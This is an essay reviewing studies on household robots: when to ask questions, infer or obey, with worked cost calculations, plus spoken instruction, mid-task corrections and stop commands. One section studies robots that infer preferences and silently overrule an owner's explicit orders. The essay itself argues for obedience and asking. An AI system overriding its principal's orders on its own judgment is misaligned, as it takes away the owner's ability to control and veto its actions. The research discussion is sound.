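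Detailed control can also change how people see the robot. In *Balancing User Control and Perceived Robot Social Agency* (Zhang, Queiroz and Sebo, 2025), 57 people visited a robot butler that took their bags, asked about their day and offered them snacks. One group could program its behaviour in detail with blocks, another could make broad adjustments with sliders and buttons, and a third couldn't change anything. Both kinds of customisation made the robot fit people's preferences better. But the broad adjustments led to a more engaging visit and better preserved the robot's "perceived social agency", the impression that it is an intelligent social being with a will of its own. According to the University of Chicago, where the study took place, people who could program fine details came to see the robot more as a preprogrammed tool.

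*Customizing Robot Personality* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with 79 people, complicates this. Some participants could adjust a robot's personality before they planned a party with it. They saw the robot as less of a social being than the other participants did, especially if it had a human shape. Yet they also reported better rapport with it, mainly when it didn't look human.

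How much this loss matters depends on what the robot is for. An owner who wants company in the evening may prefer a robot that seems to have a mind of its own. She has little obvious reason to want that in a robot that washes her crystal, and some people would be relieved to have one that is just a tool.

### Whether the feeling would be enough

A manufacturer could make customers feel in control without giving them any actual control, by adding a few sliders that change nothing, like the nonworking buttons at New York's pedestrian crossings. Customers might still rate their sense of agency highly. There would be little wrong with this if people wanted only the feeling.

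The experiments with money suggest that people want actual control, not just the feeling of it, because participants gave up earnings to make decisions that affected what happened. Most people would also feel cheated if they learned that the sliders did nothing. The man who wants cake has a reason to care about actual control that doesn't depend on his feelings.

But people may not need much control to be satisfied. *Don't patronize me!* cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) on people who had to choose between their own predictions and those of a far better algorithm. They were unwilling to use the algorithm unless they could slightly influence its result. That small influence was apparently enough for them to accept most of its judgement. Some of their reluctance may have been ordinary distrust of a machine, so their choices don't cleanly measure how much they valued control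 for its own sake.

### Choosing the goal and keeping a veto

Mahadevan and colleagues use the desire for control to argue for an interface that lets people instruct a robot in some detail. On its own, that desire seems to support a less demanding arrangement, in which a person chooses what the robot should achieve, lets it work out how, and can stop it. The man in the feeding study asked for nearly this when he wanted one command and control over the speed.

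No study described here tested that arrangement directly, but two suggest what happens when half of it is missing. The owner of Yang and colleagues' fully autonomous robot could choose goals by giving it commands, but the robot could also start chores on its own, and it could be switched off only by a physical switch on its body. Its predicted rating was 1.5. With Collier and colleagues' arm at $\alpha = 1$, the user could stop the arm at once by letting go of the joystick, but the experimenters had chosen the object and the software chose the route. The user's sense of agency was also low. A robot that offered both a choice of goal and an easy way to stop it might do better than either. The most similar robot in Yang and colleagues' study, which people taught and could take over from, scored a point higher than the autonomous one.

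The owner's veto gives her actual control only if she knows what the robot is about to do while she can still object. Forbidding it to use the dishwasher is of little use once the cycle has started. The robot also has to obey her objection, which current policies don't always do. The arm that moved an apple as told, then followed a learned pattern and moved the banana too, would not have obeyed its owner reliably in a kitchen. Such faults matter more to the argument from control than a low questionnaire score.

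People give a robot detailed instructions mostly for the other two reasons. An owner explains how to hold a glass by its thin stem because the robot might break it, or because she prefers her glasses washed a certain way. If neither reason applied, few people would want to dictate the angle of a robot's wrist, although someone who enjoys the work might.

People differ on which parts of a task are the goal and which are details. One owner might only want clean glasses and let the robot decide whether to use the sink. For another, washing her grandmother's crystal by hand is part of the goal, and she would feel she had lost control if the robot treated it as a detail.

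## When a robot should ask, infer or simply obey

A robot usually can't tell from the words "do the dishes" whether its owner considers hand-washing her grandmother's crystal part of the goal or a detail. It can ask her, infer the answer from what it has seen, or do exactly what she last told it. But questions interrupt her, and the robot's guesses and her orders can both be wrong.

### What a question has to be worth

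Suppose the robot's best guess is that the glasses should go in the dishwasher. Let $p$ be the chance that this guess is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, and $c$ what it costs the owner to answer a question. If her answer would settle the matter, the robot should ask when

$$pL > c$$

All the numbers for the glasses in this section are illustrative. Suppose asking a question counts as a loss of 1 and spoiling the crystal as a loss of 20. If the robot has a 20% chance of being wrong, acting without asking has an expected loss of 4, so it should ask. If a month of watching her lowers that chance to 3%, the expected loss falls to 0.6, and it should do the dishes without asking. The robot should ask when its chance of being wrong is above $c/L$, the loss from asking divided by the loss from a mistake, which is 5% here.

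Limited ability and unknown preferences both affect $p$. The robot may be wrong about what she wants or about whether it can wash a thin stem without snapping it. Asking about the stem helps only if she can do something about it, such as washing that glass herself.

The wish for control needs its own term. Let $v$ be the value she places on making this decision herself, apart from any effect on the glasses. The robot should then ask when

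$$pL + v > c$$

| The robot and its owner | $p$ | $pL$ | $v$ | Total, against $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New robot, owner indifferent to deciding | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0: ask |
| Experienced robot, owner indifferent | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6: act |
| Perfect guesser, owner indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0: act |
| Perfect guesser, owner wants to decide | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.0: ask |

If $v$ is greater than $c$, even a robot that always guesses correctly should ask. Better hands and data can reduce $p$ towards zero, but they don't change $v$.

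The betting experiments suggest that $v$ is above zero for some decisions, but they give no figure for dishes. Asking is also only one way to let her decide. If she can set a rule once or easily stop the robot, $v$ should count only what a question adds to that, which is probably very little for most chores. Being asked about the glasses every evening would be very annoying, even if the robot did it to respect her autonomy.

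### Wrong answers and reversible mistakes

The simple rule assumes that her answer is always right. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) drops that assumption for a robot that has just failed at something and must choose a repair. It can act on its own diagnosis or put one question to a person, who answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% of the time and wrongly 5% of the time. With $p$ again as the chance that the robot is wrong, the expected costs are

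$$\text{act} = C_r + p\,C_w, \qquad \text{ask} = C_a + C_r + 0.15\,p\,C_w + 0.05\,C_w$$

Here $C_r$ is the cost of the repair, $C_w$ the extra cost of trying the wrong repair, and $C_a$ the cost of asking. Suppose these are 1, 10 and 3. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so the robot should ask. At 80% accuracy, the expected costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act.

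The accuracy below which a robot should ask depends heavily on the penalty for asking. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 82%. With a penalty of 6 it drops to 24%, and with a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask. The threshold applies to the robot's own accuracy, so a robot that is poor at diagnosing faults should ask even about a fault that a better one would recognise at once.

If the crystal's owner answered questions this unreliably, the robot should ask only when its chance of being wrong exceeded about 12%, rather than 5%. If the robot always followed her answer, asking when that chance was below about 6% would do harm even if it didn't inconvenience her, because her occasional wrong answers would replace guesses that were nearly always right. People presumably know how they like their dishes washed better than they can diagnose a robot's fault, but she may still mishear the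 question or say yes just to end the exchange.

Some mistakes, such as snapping a stem, can't be undone, but she can correct others. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has an assistant compare the benefit of asking first with the benefit of acting and letting the user correct it. This approach achieved more of what users wanted, with fewer questions, than methods that ignored the comparison. If the robot puts a plate on the wrong shelf, the effort of moving it might count as 0.5, which is less than the trouble of answering a question. The robot should therefore never ask about the plate, even if it is certain to choose the wrong shelf.

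For this reason, a fixed rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" works badly. The robot would ask about the plate at 80% confidence, when it should act, and would not ask about the crystal at 92%, when it should, because the expected loss is 1.6. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, also criticize fixed thresholds. They had language-model agents weigh the expected gain from each question against the effort of answering it, in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, though none of the agents had a body. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people decide in much the same way in conversation, and that uncertainty leads them to ask mainly when a mistake would have serious consequences.

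### KnowNo and the threshold for doubt

All this requires the robot to estimate $p$ reasonably well, and language models can be confidently wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a statistical method for handling this problem. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when two bowls are on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

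A language model first lists four plausible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option $y$ a score $f(y)$ between 0 and 1. The robot keeps the options whose scores reach a threshold:

$$C = \{\,y : f(y) \ge 1-\hat q\,\}$$

If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

KnowNo sets the threshold using about 400 practice situations in which the team already knew the right option. To be right 85% of the time, it makes the threshold just low enough that the right option met it in slightly more than 85% of those situations. This technique, conformal prediction, guarantees that the set will include the right option at least 85% of the time in new situations of the same kind.

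Suppose the model scores the dishwasher at 0.70, the sink at 0.25 and leaving the glasses on the counter at 0.05. With a threshold of 0.2, the dishwasher and the sink both remain options, so the robot asks which to use. With a threshold of 0.3, only the dishwasher remains, so the robot puts the glasses there without asking.

The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor. The threshold then falls, more options pass it, and the robot asks for help more often. In a test with kitchen tasks, KnowNo needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with the weaker GPT-3.5, and it met its target with both.

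A real robot using KnowNo in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, chose the right plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan but not whether the arm carries it out. When a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, KnowNo raised success from 38% to 74%, but it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. Newer models would presumably need less help.

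The guarantee also assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly, that people answer faithfully and that the practice situations resemble those in the home. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting practice situations with the user, but labelling 400 of them took from an hour and a half to four hours. The 85% is an average over all situations, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts no more than putting a block on the wrong side of a dish.

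### Waiting before asking again

KnowNo has no memory of how recently it last bothered someone. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, include this in a system for cooking with a person. The robot keeps a list of $n$ dishes that she may be making, with a probability for each, and measures its uncertainty by the entropy $H$. It asks when

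$$H > C_q(t)\,\log n, \qquad H = -\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)$$

The cost of interrupting, $C_q(t)$, is highest just after a question. It then falls in a straight line until it reaches a minimum.

In the glasses example, suppose the threshold for asking starts at 1 after each question and falls to 0.3 over ten minutes. If the robot gives the dishwasher a probability of 80% and the sink 20%, its uncertainty is 0.72, where 1 is the maximum for two options. It asks once the threshold has fallen below 0.72, about four minutes after its last question. At 97% and 3%, its uncertainty is only 0.19, which is below the lowest threshold, so it never asks.

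Letting the penalty for asking fall with time is sensible, since a third question within a minute annoys people more than the first. But the rule leaves out $L$, so it treats an 80–20 doubt about crystal the same as an 80–20 doubt about which tea towel to use. It also compares the penalty with all of the robot's uncertainty, though one question may remove only part of it. The robot does choose its question by how much uncertainty the answer should remove. For example, when it was unsure whether someone was making a salad, it asked whether she would use the pan or the bowl.

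Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions. Letting the robot ask questions, an average of 1.94 per session, raised the share of steps at which it had identified the right dish from 57.5% to 75.2% and cut unneeded steps from 4.90 to 4.10. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, which must have helped. The real-world evidence is three trials with members of the research group, in which the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step.

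Scoring such systems is awkward too, because a robot can always buy accuracy with more questions. *PACT* (2026) divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step:

$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}$$

A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks at every other step scores 0.60, while one that is right 65% of the time and never asks scores 0.65. Ranking the second robot higher may be correct if they are handling cutlery, but it is plainly wrong if they are handling crystal. A developer who trained a robot to maximise this score would teach it to risk breaking things rather than ask.

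### How people take to being asked

The cost $c$ is a guess in most of this work. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring it by having people teach a robot about household objects. Smart glasses show the robot what the wearer sees. In the motivating example, a robot serves coffee in the wrong mug and later asks about the owner's mug when it sees her pouring coffee into it.

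EgoAsk scores each gap in its knowledge from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the person is doing and from 0 to 2 for usefulness in future tasks, then asks about the gap with the highest product. Counting future tasks makes sense because the robot can store the answer and use it again. Suppose we rate her annoyance at getting the wrong mug as 2 and at being asked a question as 1, and the robot has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong mug. The expected annoyance from not asking is 0.4 on one morning, too little to justify the question. But if she would put up with the wrong mug for a month without saying anything, it is 12 over the month, so the robot should ask.

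Eighteen people, aged 19 to 33 and mostly undergraduates, put away three sets of five objects in a laboratory arranged as a home. In one round they decided for themselves what to tell the robot. In another, the robot asked questions after they finished tidying, and in another it asked while they tidied. The order of the rounds varied between participants. They rated each round on scales from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning a greater burden.

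| Rating | Person decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot still lacks | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

The clearest result is in the top row, which includes worry about leaving something out. People found it much easier when the robot asked, either during the task (p = 0.007) or afterwards (p = 0.002), than when the person decided, and both differences are statistically significant. People can know their own habits without knowing which ones to tell a robot about. One participant hadn't thought to explain which cup was for which drink until the robot asked.

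The interruption scores are much weaker evidence. Questions during the task scored as the most disruptive, as expected, but the test across all three rounds was not significant (p = 0.096). Asking during the task scored higher than asking afterwards (p = 0.046), but this difference would not be significant after correcting for three comparisons. With 18 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so the result doesn't show that questions during a task are harmless.

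Overall workload hardly differed. Even so, 11 of the 18 participants ranked questions during the task first, five preferred questions afterwards, and two preferred to decide what to teach. One said, "I'd rather be interrupted a few times on the spot than keep worrying afterwards". This suggests that a question can save the owner some effort as well as require some, so $c$ may be lower in a new household than designers assume. But the participants spent only one session tidying someone else's objects, and an owner might feel differently after many questions about her own. Hu and colleagues also didn't check whether the robot learned the right things.

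The best time for a robot to ask questions probably depends on what the person is doing. In two studies reported in *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people preferred a robot that asked all its questions at once. That robot was searching a building for a particular object, such as one of several cabinets, so each separate question would have made the person return to a task they had handed over. In the EgoAsk study, by contrast, people already had the object in their hands.

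How the robot words its question also matters. Kwon and colleagues' robot collects several candidates, finds a feature that divides them, and asks a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the cabinet is near a mirror. On one set of simulated searches, it asked 2.2 questions, compared with 1.2 for a method that asked for descriptions, but the answers shrank from about 110 tokens (roughly, words) to about four. Success rose from 10.5% to 23.7%, which is still poor. A language model played the user in those searches, but people also preferred the yes-or-no questions. Counting questions, as *PACT* does, leaves out the effort of answering them, and two yes-or-no answers can be less trouble than one description.

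*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) also describes a system designed to ask questions that people can answer easily. It considers colour, size, shape, printed text, material and illustrations, and asks about the feature that should narrow the choice most. If four cups are all different colours, and two are large and two small, asking about colour identifies the cup, while asking about size leaves two. When several features would narrow the choice equally, the system picks the one that people remembered best in a survey of 1,200. They remembered colour best for cups and printed text best for books and drinks, and size came last for every type of object.

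When online participants answered its questions about photographs of everyday objects, the system identified the right object 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when a general model wrote its own question and 73.7% when that model chose a single feature to ask about. Participants also ranked the system's questions easiest to answer, with an average rank of 1.36 out of 3. But Terashima and colleagues didn't test a version that narrowed the choice efficiently but ignored memory, so the survey may have contributed little. They tested one question at a time, without a real robot, on scenes where a single well-chosen question was enough.

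### Overriding an explicit order

A robot may have reason to ask or infer even when an order is clear, because people misspeak, forget and choose badly. A robot that has watched its owner for a year might have good grounds to think that an order is a mistake.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that always carries out the latest order with one that treats every order as evidence of what the person wants, then does whatever seems best for her. They model a person who usually gives good orders but sometimes slips:

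$$P(\text{order } a) \propto e^{\,Q(a;\,\theta)/\beta}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for what she cares about, $Q(a;\theta)$ for how good action $a$ would be for her, and $\beta$ for how error-prone she is. When $\beta$ is close to zero, she nearly always orders the best action, and when it is very large, her orders are random.

A robot that infers what someone wants from many orders can average out mistakes that an obedient robot would carry out. Suppose a woman wants her crystal washed in the sink but, about one evening in ten, is tired and says "dishwasher". An obedient robot puts the crystal in the dishwasher on those evenings. A robot that considers all her orders together concludes after a few weeks that she prefers the sink, and uses it every night, even when she says "dishwasher".

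Milli and colleagues prove that, in their model, a robot that infers as well as possible what a person wants never does worse on average than one that simply obeys her. The two do equally well only if the best inference always leads the robot to obey, which requires a person who never errs. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by inferring, though it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best action available.

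The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the robot and the person want the same outcome, that she knows what she wants, and that what she wants doesn't change. It also assumes that her errors follow the formula, so bad mistakes are rarer than small ones, and that what she cares about is a weighted sum of features, all of which are in the robot's model.

The advantage can disappear if the last assumption fails. For example, she might say "dishwasher" one evening in ten because a guest with a cold has drunk from the glasses and she wants them washed very hot. The robot's model covers clouding, breakage and time, but not germs. It can't distinguish her orders from a tired person's slips, so it overrules her on the very evenings when she has a reason it doesn't know about. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot that lacked some relevant features obeyed too little and could do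 worse than one that simply obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that simply obeyed, so a designer in doubt should include too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a way for the robot to detect the problem. Some preference can explain almost any single order, so a robot that considers each order alone and uses the best-fitting explanation should nearly always agree with it. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless and checks how often it would have agreed. If it would often have disagreed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. This check worked in simulation, where the missing features affected most orders, but it could easily miss a reason that comes up only a few times a year, like the guest with a cold.

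Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. That seems right for a household robot, and their model arguably understates the case for obedience. In the model, the value of an action doesn't depend on who chose it, so there is no $v$. But an owner who minds being overruled loses something each time, even when the glasses come out better. A robot that leaves out this loss is missing a feature in Milli and colleagues' sense.

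Unlike their robot, a real one can also ask, which removes most of the reason to override anyone silently. Suppose the owner wants an exception on 5% of evenings and misspeaks on 1% of the others. When the robot hears "dishwasher", there is about a 16% chance that she has misspoken. She probably means it, so ignoring her would be foolish. But 16% of 20 is 3.2, so it is worth asking, "The crystal too?" If she says yes, the robot should load the crystal.

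If wrongly ignoring her also carried a loss of 20, overruling her would have an expected loss of 1 even if the robot were 95% sure that she had misspoken. Asking a question carries the same loss, so any value she placed on deciding for herself would make asking the better choice.

A robot can check some corrections about facts. If the user says that a glass is already clean, the robot can look. If it accepts every correction without checking, it will put dirty glasses back in the cupboard when the user is mistaken. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) studies this situation in simulated household tasks where the user's corrections may be wrong and the robot can gather evidence before accepting them, though doing so uses resources. Preferences can't be checked this way, because looking at the glass won't show that the user is wrong to want it washed by hand.

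That leaves a few cases where a robot should override an order without asking, mainly when someone could get hurt before an answer arrives. These cases may be rarer than they seem, since even the simulated pan of overheating oil took nearly three minutes to catch fire, leaving time to ask. Who gives the order also matters. In Milli and colleagues' example, a self-driving car should give way when its owner takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

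## Instructing a robot in words, before and during the task

An owner usually speaks aloud to give her robot an order, answer its question or tell it she has changed her mind, because speech leaves her hands free and works from across the kitchen. Suppose she says, "Wash the wine glasses gently and put them on the top shelf." Many robots first convert the sound to text, which leaves out her tone of voice and anything she was pointing at. They then give the text directly to a VLA, have a general model break it into subtasks, or have a model write a program. Each method can lose a different part of what she meant.

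### From sentence to motion

In a VLA such as π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, words can affect the arm's movement very quickly. The policy computes 50 steps of movement at a time, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the policy computes again (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). Most of the team's robots take 50 steps a second, so the words can influence the movement two or three times a second.

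But the owner has no written plan to check, and the policy may not respond to her words at all, or may respond to "glasses" and "shelf" but not to "gently".

Hi Robot, a 2025 system from Physical Intelligence, uses a general high-level model to read the request and give a VLA one short subtask at a time, such as "pick up the wine glass". According to *ExpressMM* (2026), a paper on robots that people can interrupt, Hi Robot followed instructions more accurately and got further through its tasks than a VLA alone. It also performed better than a version with GPT-4o as the high-level model.

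The weak point here is the handover from the high-level model to the VLA. "Gently" applies to every step, but the VLA receives it only if the high-level model repeats it in each subtask. Even a well-chosen subtask leaves many details unspecified. Ai and colleagues point out that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. But the owner can at least read the subtasks, so she has some chance of noticing that "gently" is missing.

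The third method goes back to Code as Policies, a 2022 project in which Google researchers had a language model write programs that call a robot's skills. For the wine glasses, such a program might look like this:

```
for glass in find("wine glass"):
    wash(glass, force=2)
    place(glass, shelf="top")
```

The loop covers every glass the robot finds, and a programmer could check it in seconds. But "gently" has become a force setting of 2, which the owner might think is too hard. If the washing skill had no force setting, the program could not express "gently". *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* warns that a sound decision can still fail because the model supplies the wrong values, such as a distance in the wrong unit. A program may also carry out several actions before the model checks the scene again, so it could continue after a glass has rolled away.

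### Putting more than a sentence in the prompt

π0.7 tries to close the gap between what to do and how to do it by adding to the prompt. Besides the task and the current subtask, the prompt can include how long the whole job should take, a quality score from 1 to 5, a label for whether the robot is making a mistake, and up to three pictures of how the scene should look after the next bit of progress. In one of Ai and colleagues' examples, the task is to peel vegetables, the subtask is to pick up the peeler, the length is 8,000 steps and the quality is 5. At 50 steps a second, that gives the robot two minutes and 40 seconds.

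The labels let the team train the model on recordings of slow, clumsy and failed attempts, which would normally teach a robot bad habits. If each recording carries a label, the model can learn what a poor attempt looks like, and the user can still ask for a good one. In a laundry-folding test, a version without labels could get worse as the team added lower-quality recordings, while a version with labels kept improving.

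These settings don't let an owner specify how she wants a job done. The team always set the quality to 5 and set the length so that the robot worked faster than in about 85% of the recordings of that task. A 5 for folding reflects what the people labelling the recordings considered a good fold, which may not be how she likes her shirts folded.

The pictures don't contain her preferences either, because a separate image model generates them from the camera view and the same subtask text. If she hasn't mentioned how to hold a wine glass, the picture will probably show a grip common in the image model's training data.

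Even so, the pictures help the robot follow the instructions she does give. The team asked π0.7 to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although all its recordings of that task showed food going from the fridge to the microwave, and found the pictures critical to success. The team also asked it to put dishes in the bin and rubbish in the dish tub, the reverse of what it had learned. π0.7 did far better on both tasks than Physical Intelligence's earlier models. This is real progress against the vision shortcut, but it was shown on only two tasks, both chosen by the developer.

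### Coaching a robot through a new job

The same ability to follow instructions lets a person talk π0.7 through a job it hasn't practised. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes asking the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. With only that command, the robot did only part of the task, after a few false starts. It performed much better when a person gave it one step at a time, such as opening the air fryer or picking up the sweet potato.

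Ai and colleagues scored this task out of four, with one point each for opening the air fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the air fryer. They also coached the robot through emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel, which has seven scored steps, including turning the oven's knob and fetching a plate from an overhead cabinet. The company's earlier models did very poorly with the same kind of coaching because they couldn't follow the individual steps well enough. The team puts π0.7's success rate at 60% to 80% on tasks it wasn't trained to do, with or without a coach, compared with over 90% on many familiar tasks.

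The team then trained a high-level policy to take over from the coach. The training data paired each of the coach's sentences with the camera images, the overall task and the steps given so far, so the policy learned which sentence should come next. On five new tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this policy as it had with live coaching, and nobody had to steer the arm to produce new training data.

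It is debatable how new the air fryer task was. Physical Intelligence searched its training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from a public collection called DROID. It said these looked quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in a DROID recording an arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data they can't be sure which tasks are new.

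The objection weakens the claim that the robot combined old skills in a new way, but it does little to weaken the case for coaching. If the robot had already learned most of the task from recordings, it's even more striking that it didn't finish when given a plain command but did when given a series of smaller ones. Like any correction, though, coaching can't supply a movement the robot hasn't learned.

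How well coaching works also depends on the coach. Someone who works with π0.7 every day probably knows which phrases it responds to, while an owner would have to find out by trial and error. The owner also couldn't retrain the high-level policy, so she would have to repeat her coaching until someone else did.

Coaching that makes up for a robot's limited ability tends to become unnecessary, because the robot can learn from each session. Whether the robot also learns its owner's preferences depends on whose sessions its policy is trained on. If an owner always has the robot rinse a glass before soaping it, a policy trained on her sessions would probably keep that order, but one trained on sessions from thousands of homes might not.

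### Changing the instruction halfway

Speaking to a robot while it works predates the coaching of π0.7. In Google's Interactive Language project of 2022, people used a stream of short commands to direct an arm as it pushed blocks around a table. In YAY Robot ("Yell At Your Robot"), from 2024, a high-level policy gave instructions in words to a low-level one, so a person could replace an instruction with a better one. Its developers also used those corrections to improve the high-level policy, much as the π0.7 team later did with coaching.

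A correction is only useful if it takes effect in time, and accounts differ on how quickly these systems respond. *ExpressMM* reports that Hi Robot's high-level model runs again as soon as the user speaks. But *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hi Robot, YAY Robot and similar systems must first finish their current small action or computation, and often can't be interrupted mid-movement. Both accounts could be right, since a high-level model can issue a new subtask immediately while the arm is still completing the last one.

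Liu and colleagues' humanoid robot runs two copies of the same model. One controls the current task while the other listens. If the owner asks a question, the listening copy answers and the arm keeps working. If she gives a new order, the listening copy halts the other and takes over the robot. The robot switched tasks correctly in 28 of 30 trials. In the other two, the model didn't recognise the new order as something to act on and only replied to it.

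Before it starts the new task, this robot returns to its starting position by reversing its recent movements. That may be a safe way to withdraw an empty hand from a shelf, but it seems a poor idea after the robot has tipped out a glass of water, because reversing the movement won't put the water back. The developers plan to look for smoother ways to switch between tasks.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives an example that shows how much a good switch involves. The robot's hand is closing on a red cup when the user says, "Not the red cup, the blue one." A monitor has to detect the correction immediately. The monitor is a small, fast program that watches for speech, collisions and people entering the workspace. It has to run alongside the planner as a separate program because the planner is too slow.

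The planner then has to work out which parts of the original request have changed. "The blue one" means the blue cup only because the user had been talking about cups, and she still wants it on the dining table, though she didn't repeat that. A VLA that received only the new sentence would have no destination and might reach for the red cup because the sentence mentions it.

Next, the planner cancels the grasp. The arm may still be moving after the cancellation is sent, so the software has to confirm that it has stopped and that the robot can safely hold its position. Otherwise the old skill and the new one could both control the arm at the same time. If the hand has already lifted the red cup, the robot also needs somewhere to put it, which the user hasn't specified.

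The robot should look again only after this. The arm may have nudged the blue cup, or the user may have moved it while she was speaking, so the robot's earlier picture of the shelf may be out of date. The robot then makes a new plan and reaches for the blue cup.

Existing systems cover parts of this sequence. When a new request arrives, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 2 interrupts its reasoning and any pending skill calls. This covers the cancellation step but not the confirmation that the arm has stopped moving. Another system, MIRA, listens continuously and lets a person interrupt its movements. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that people talk to, notes that MIRA's experiments on a real robot included interruptions. Those experiments did not test the whole chain, which includes checking that the speaker has the authority to change the task, checking that the result is right, and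 repairing whatever the abandoned action had already done.

In a busy kitchen, it matters who can change a robot's task. A robot that listens all the time will pick up the television, phone calls and children saying which cups they want. If it treats every sentence as an order, whoever spoke last can override the owner.

### The stop command

"Stop" is the simplest instruction a person can give a robot. It mentions no object or place, so there is little to misinterpret, and the robot mainly has to stop quickly and every time. It is also the most important instruction for control, because an owner who can't stop her robot can't veto what it does.

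Liu and colleagues' robot stopped in all 30 trials. That is a good result, but 30 trials are too few to show that a safety function is reliable. A robot that failed to stop one time in ten would still have about a 4% chance of stopping in all 30 ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$). The team also had to teach the model to stop, because before training it gave the correct response to an emergency stop in 0% of tests. They inserted a shout of "Stop!" at random points in recordings of tasks and trained the model to answer with a halt signal. It then responded correctly in 100% of tests.

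They don't report how long the arm took to stop. Ai and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* give times for other steps, which indicate how long a stop command might be delayed if it had to pass through those steps.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| π0.7 computes its next movements | 0.04 to 0.13 seconds |
| Hi Robot's high-level model makes a decision | about 1 second |
| π0.7's image model generates new pictures | 1.25 seconds |
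| VITA-E replies to the user aloud | 2.26 seconds on average |
| GPT-6 Astra makes one decision, with the whole task so far in its prompt | 18.3 seconds on average |

π0.7 can spend up to half a second carrying out movements it has already planned, on top of its computing time, so new words could take about 0.6 seconds to affect the arm, not counting speech recognition. A hand moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel about 15 centimetres in that time. If stopping took as long as one of VITA-E's spoken replies, the hand would travel more than half a metre. Stopping is probably faster because the robot doesn't have to produce speech, but people shouldn't have to guess how long it takes.

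Part of the delay comes before the owner speaks. *Mirror Eyes* (2025), a study of whether a robot's eyes could help people understand what it was doing, timed how long 33 people took to say "stop" when the robot made a mistake. A person has to work out what the robot is about to do and realise that it's wrong before she can object. A robot that shows its next step in advance may therefore give her more time than a faster processor would.

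*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes that the stop command bypass the slow planner. The monitor would apply fixed safety rules and have the robot's lowest-level controller slow or halt the motion at once, and the planner would adjust its plan afterwards. This is surely right, since a person shouldn't have to wait 18 seconds for a general model to confirm that she meant it. But the robot can't simply cut its power, because a humanoid has to keep its balance and a hand holding a glass has to keep its grip.

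A fast monitor will sometimes react to a "stop" from the television. That is acceptable because a needless pause does far less harm than a broken glass. The robot should also accept "stop" from more people than it accepts other orders from. A guest should arguably be able to stop the robot, even if she isn't allowed to tell it to do the laundry.

Relying on speech alone to stop a robot would be unwise, since a running tap can drown out a voice and some people can't speak clearly. The joystick-controlled arm in Collier and colleagues' study halted when the user let go, so stopping it didn't depend on a model interpreting words correctly. Owners will have fewer reasons to stop better robots, but even a rarely used stop command has to work every time.

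### What is hard to put into words

Other instructions need much more detail than "stop", and people's descriptions are often vague. "The glass next to the sink" may fit three glasses. General models have become better at interpreting unusual descriptions, and π0.7 followed requests such as picking up the fruit on the largest plate more reliably than its predecessors did. But if a description fits several objects, the robot still has to ask or guess.

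Training data can hide this problem. When Liu and colleagues had a model write practice instructions for their robot, they told the model to avoid words such as "near", "beside" and "next to" because these could apply to many objects. Owners use those words all the time, so a robot trained only on such careful sentences could struggle in a real kitchen.

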